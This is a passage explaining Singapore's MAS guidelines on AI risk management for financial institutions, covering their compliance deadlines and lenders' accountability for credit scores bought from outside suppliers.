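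MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the key expectations: clear accountability, management of risks throughout a system's life, control of AI supplied by other companies, and effort in proportion to risk. These expectations concern how a firm manages its models, not which facts it may score.

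Lenders have until 7 October 2027 to meet the requirements on oversight and risk management systems, and until 7 October 2028 to meet those on life-cycle controls and staff capability, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. A credit score built today could therefore be in use for nearly two years before the life-cycle controls apply. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

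Many lenders buy credit scores or the software that produces them, so the expectation on outside suppliers could matter a good deal for credit scoring. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions will be accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if another company developed or operates it. A lender that buys a score would have good reason to ask the supplier whether it uses age or dependents, and how leaving them out affects the results.
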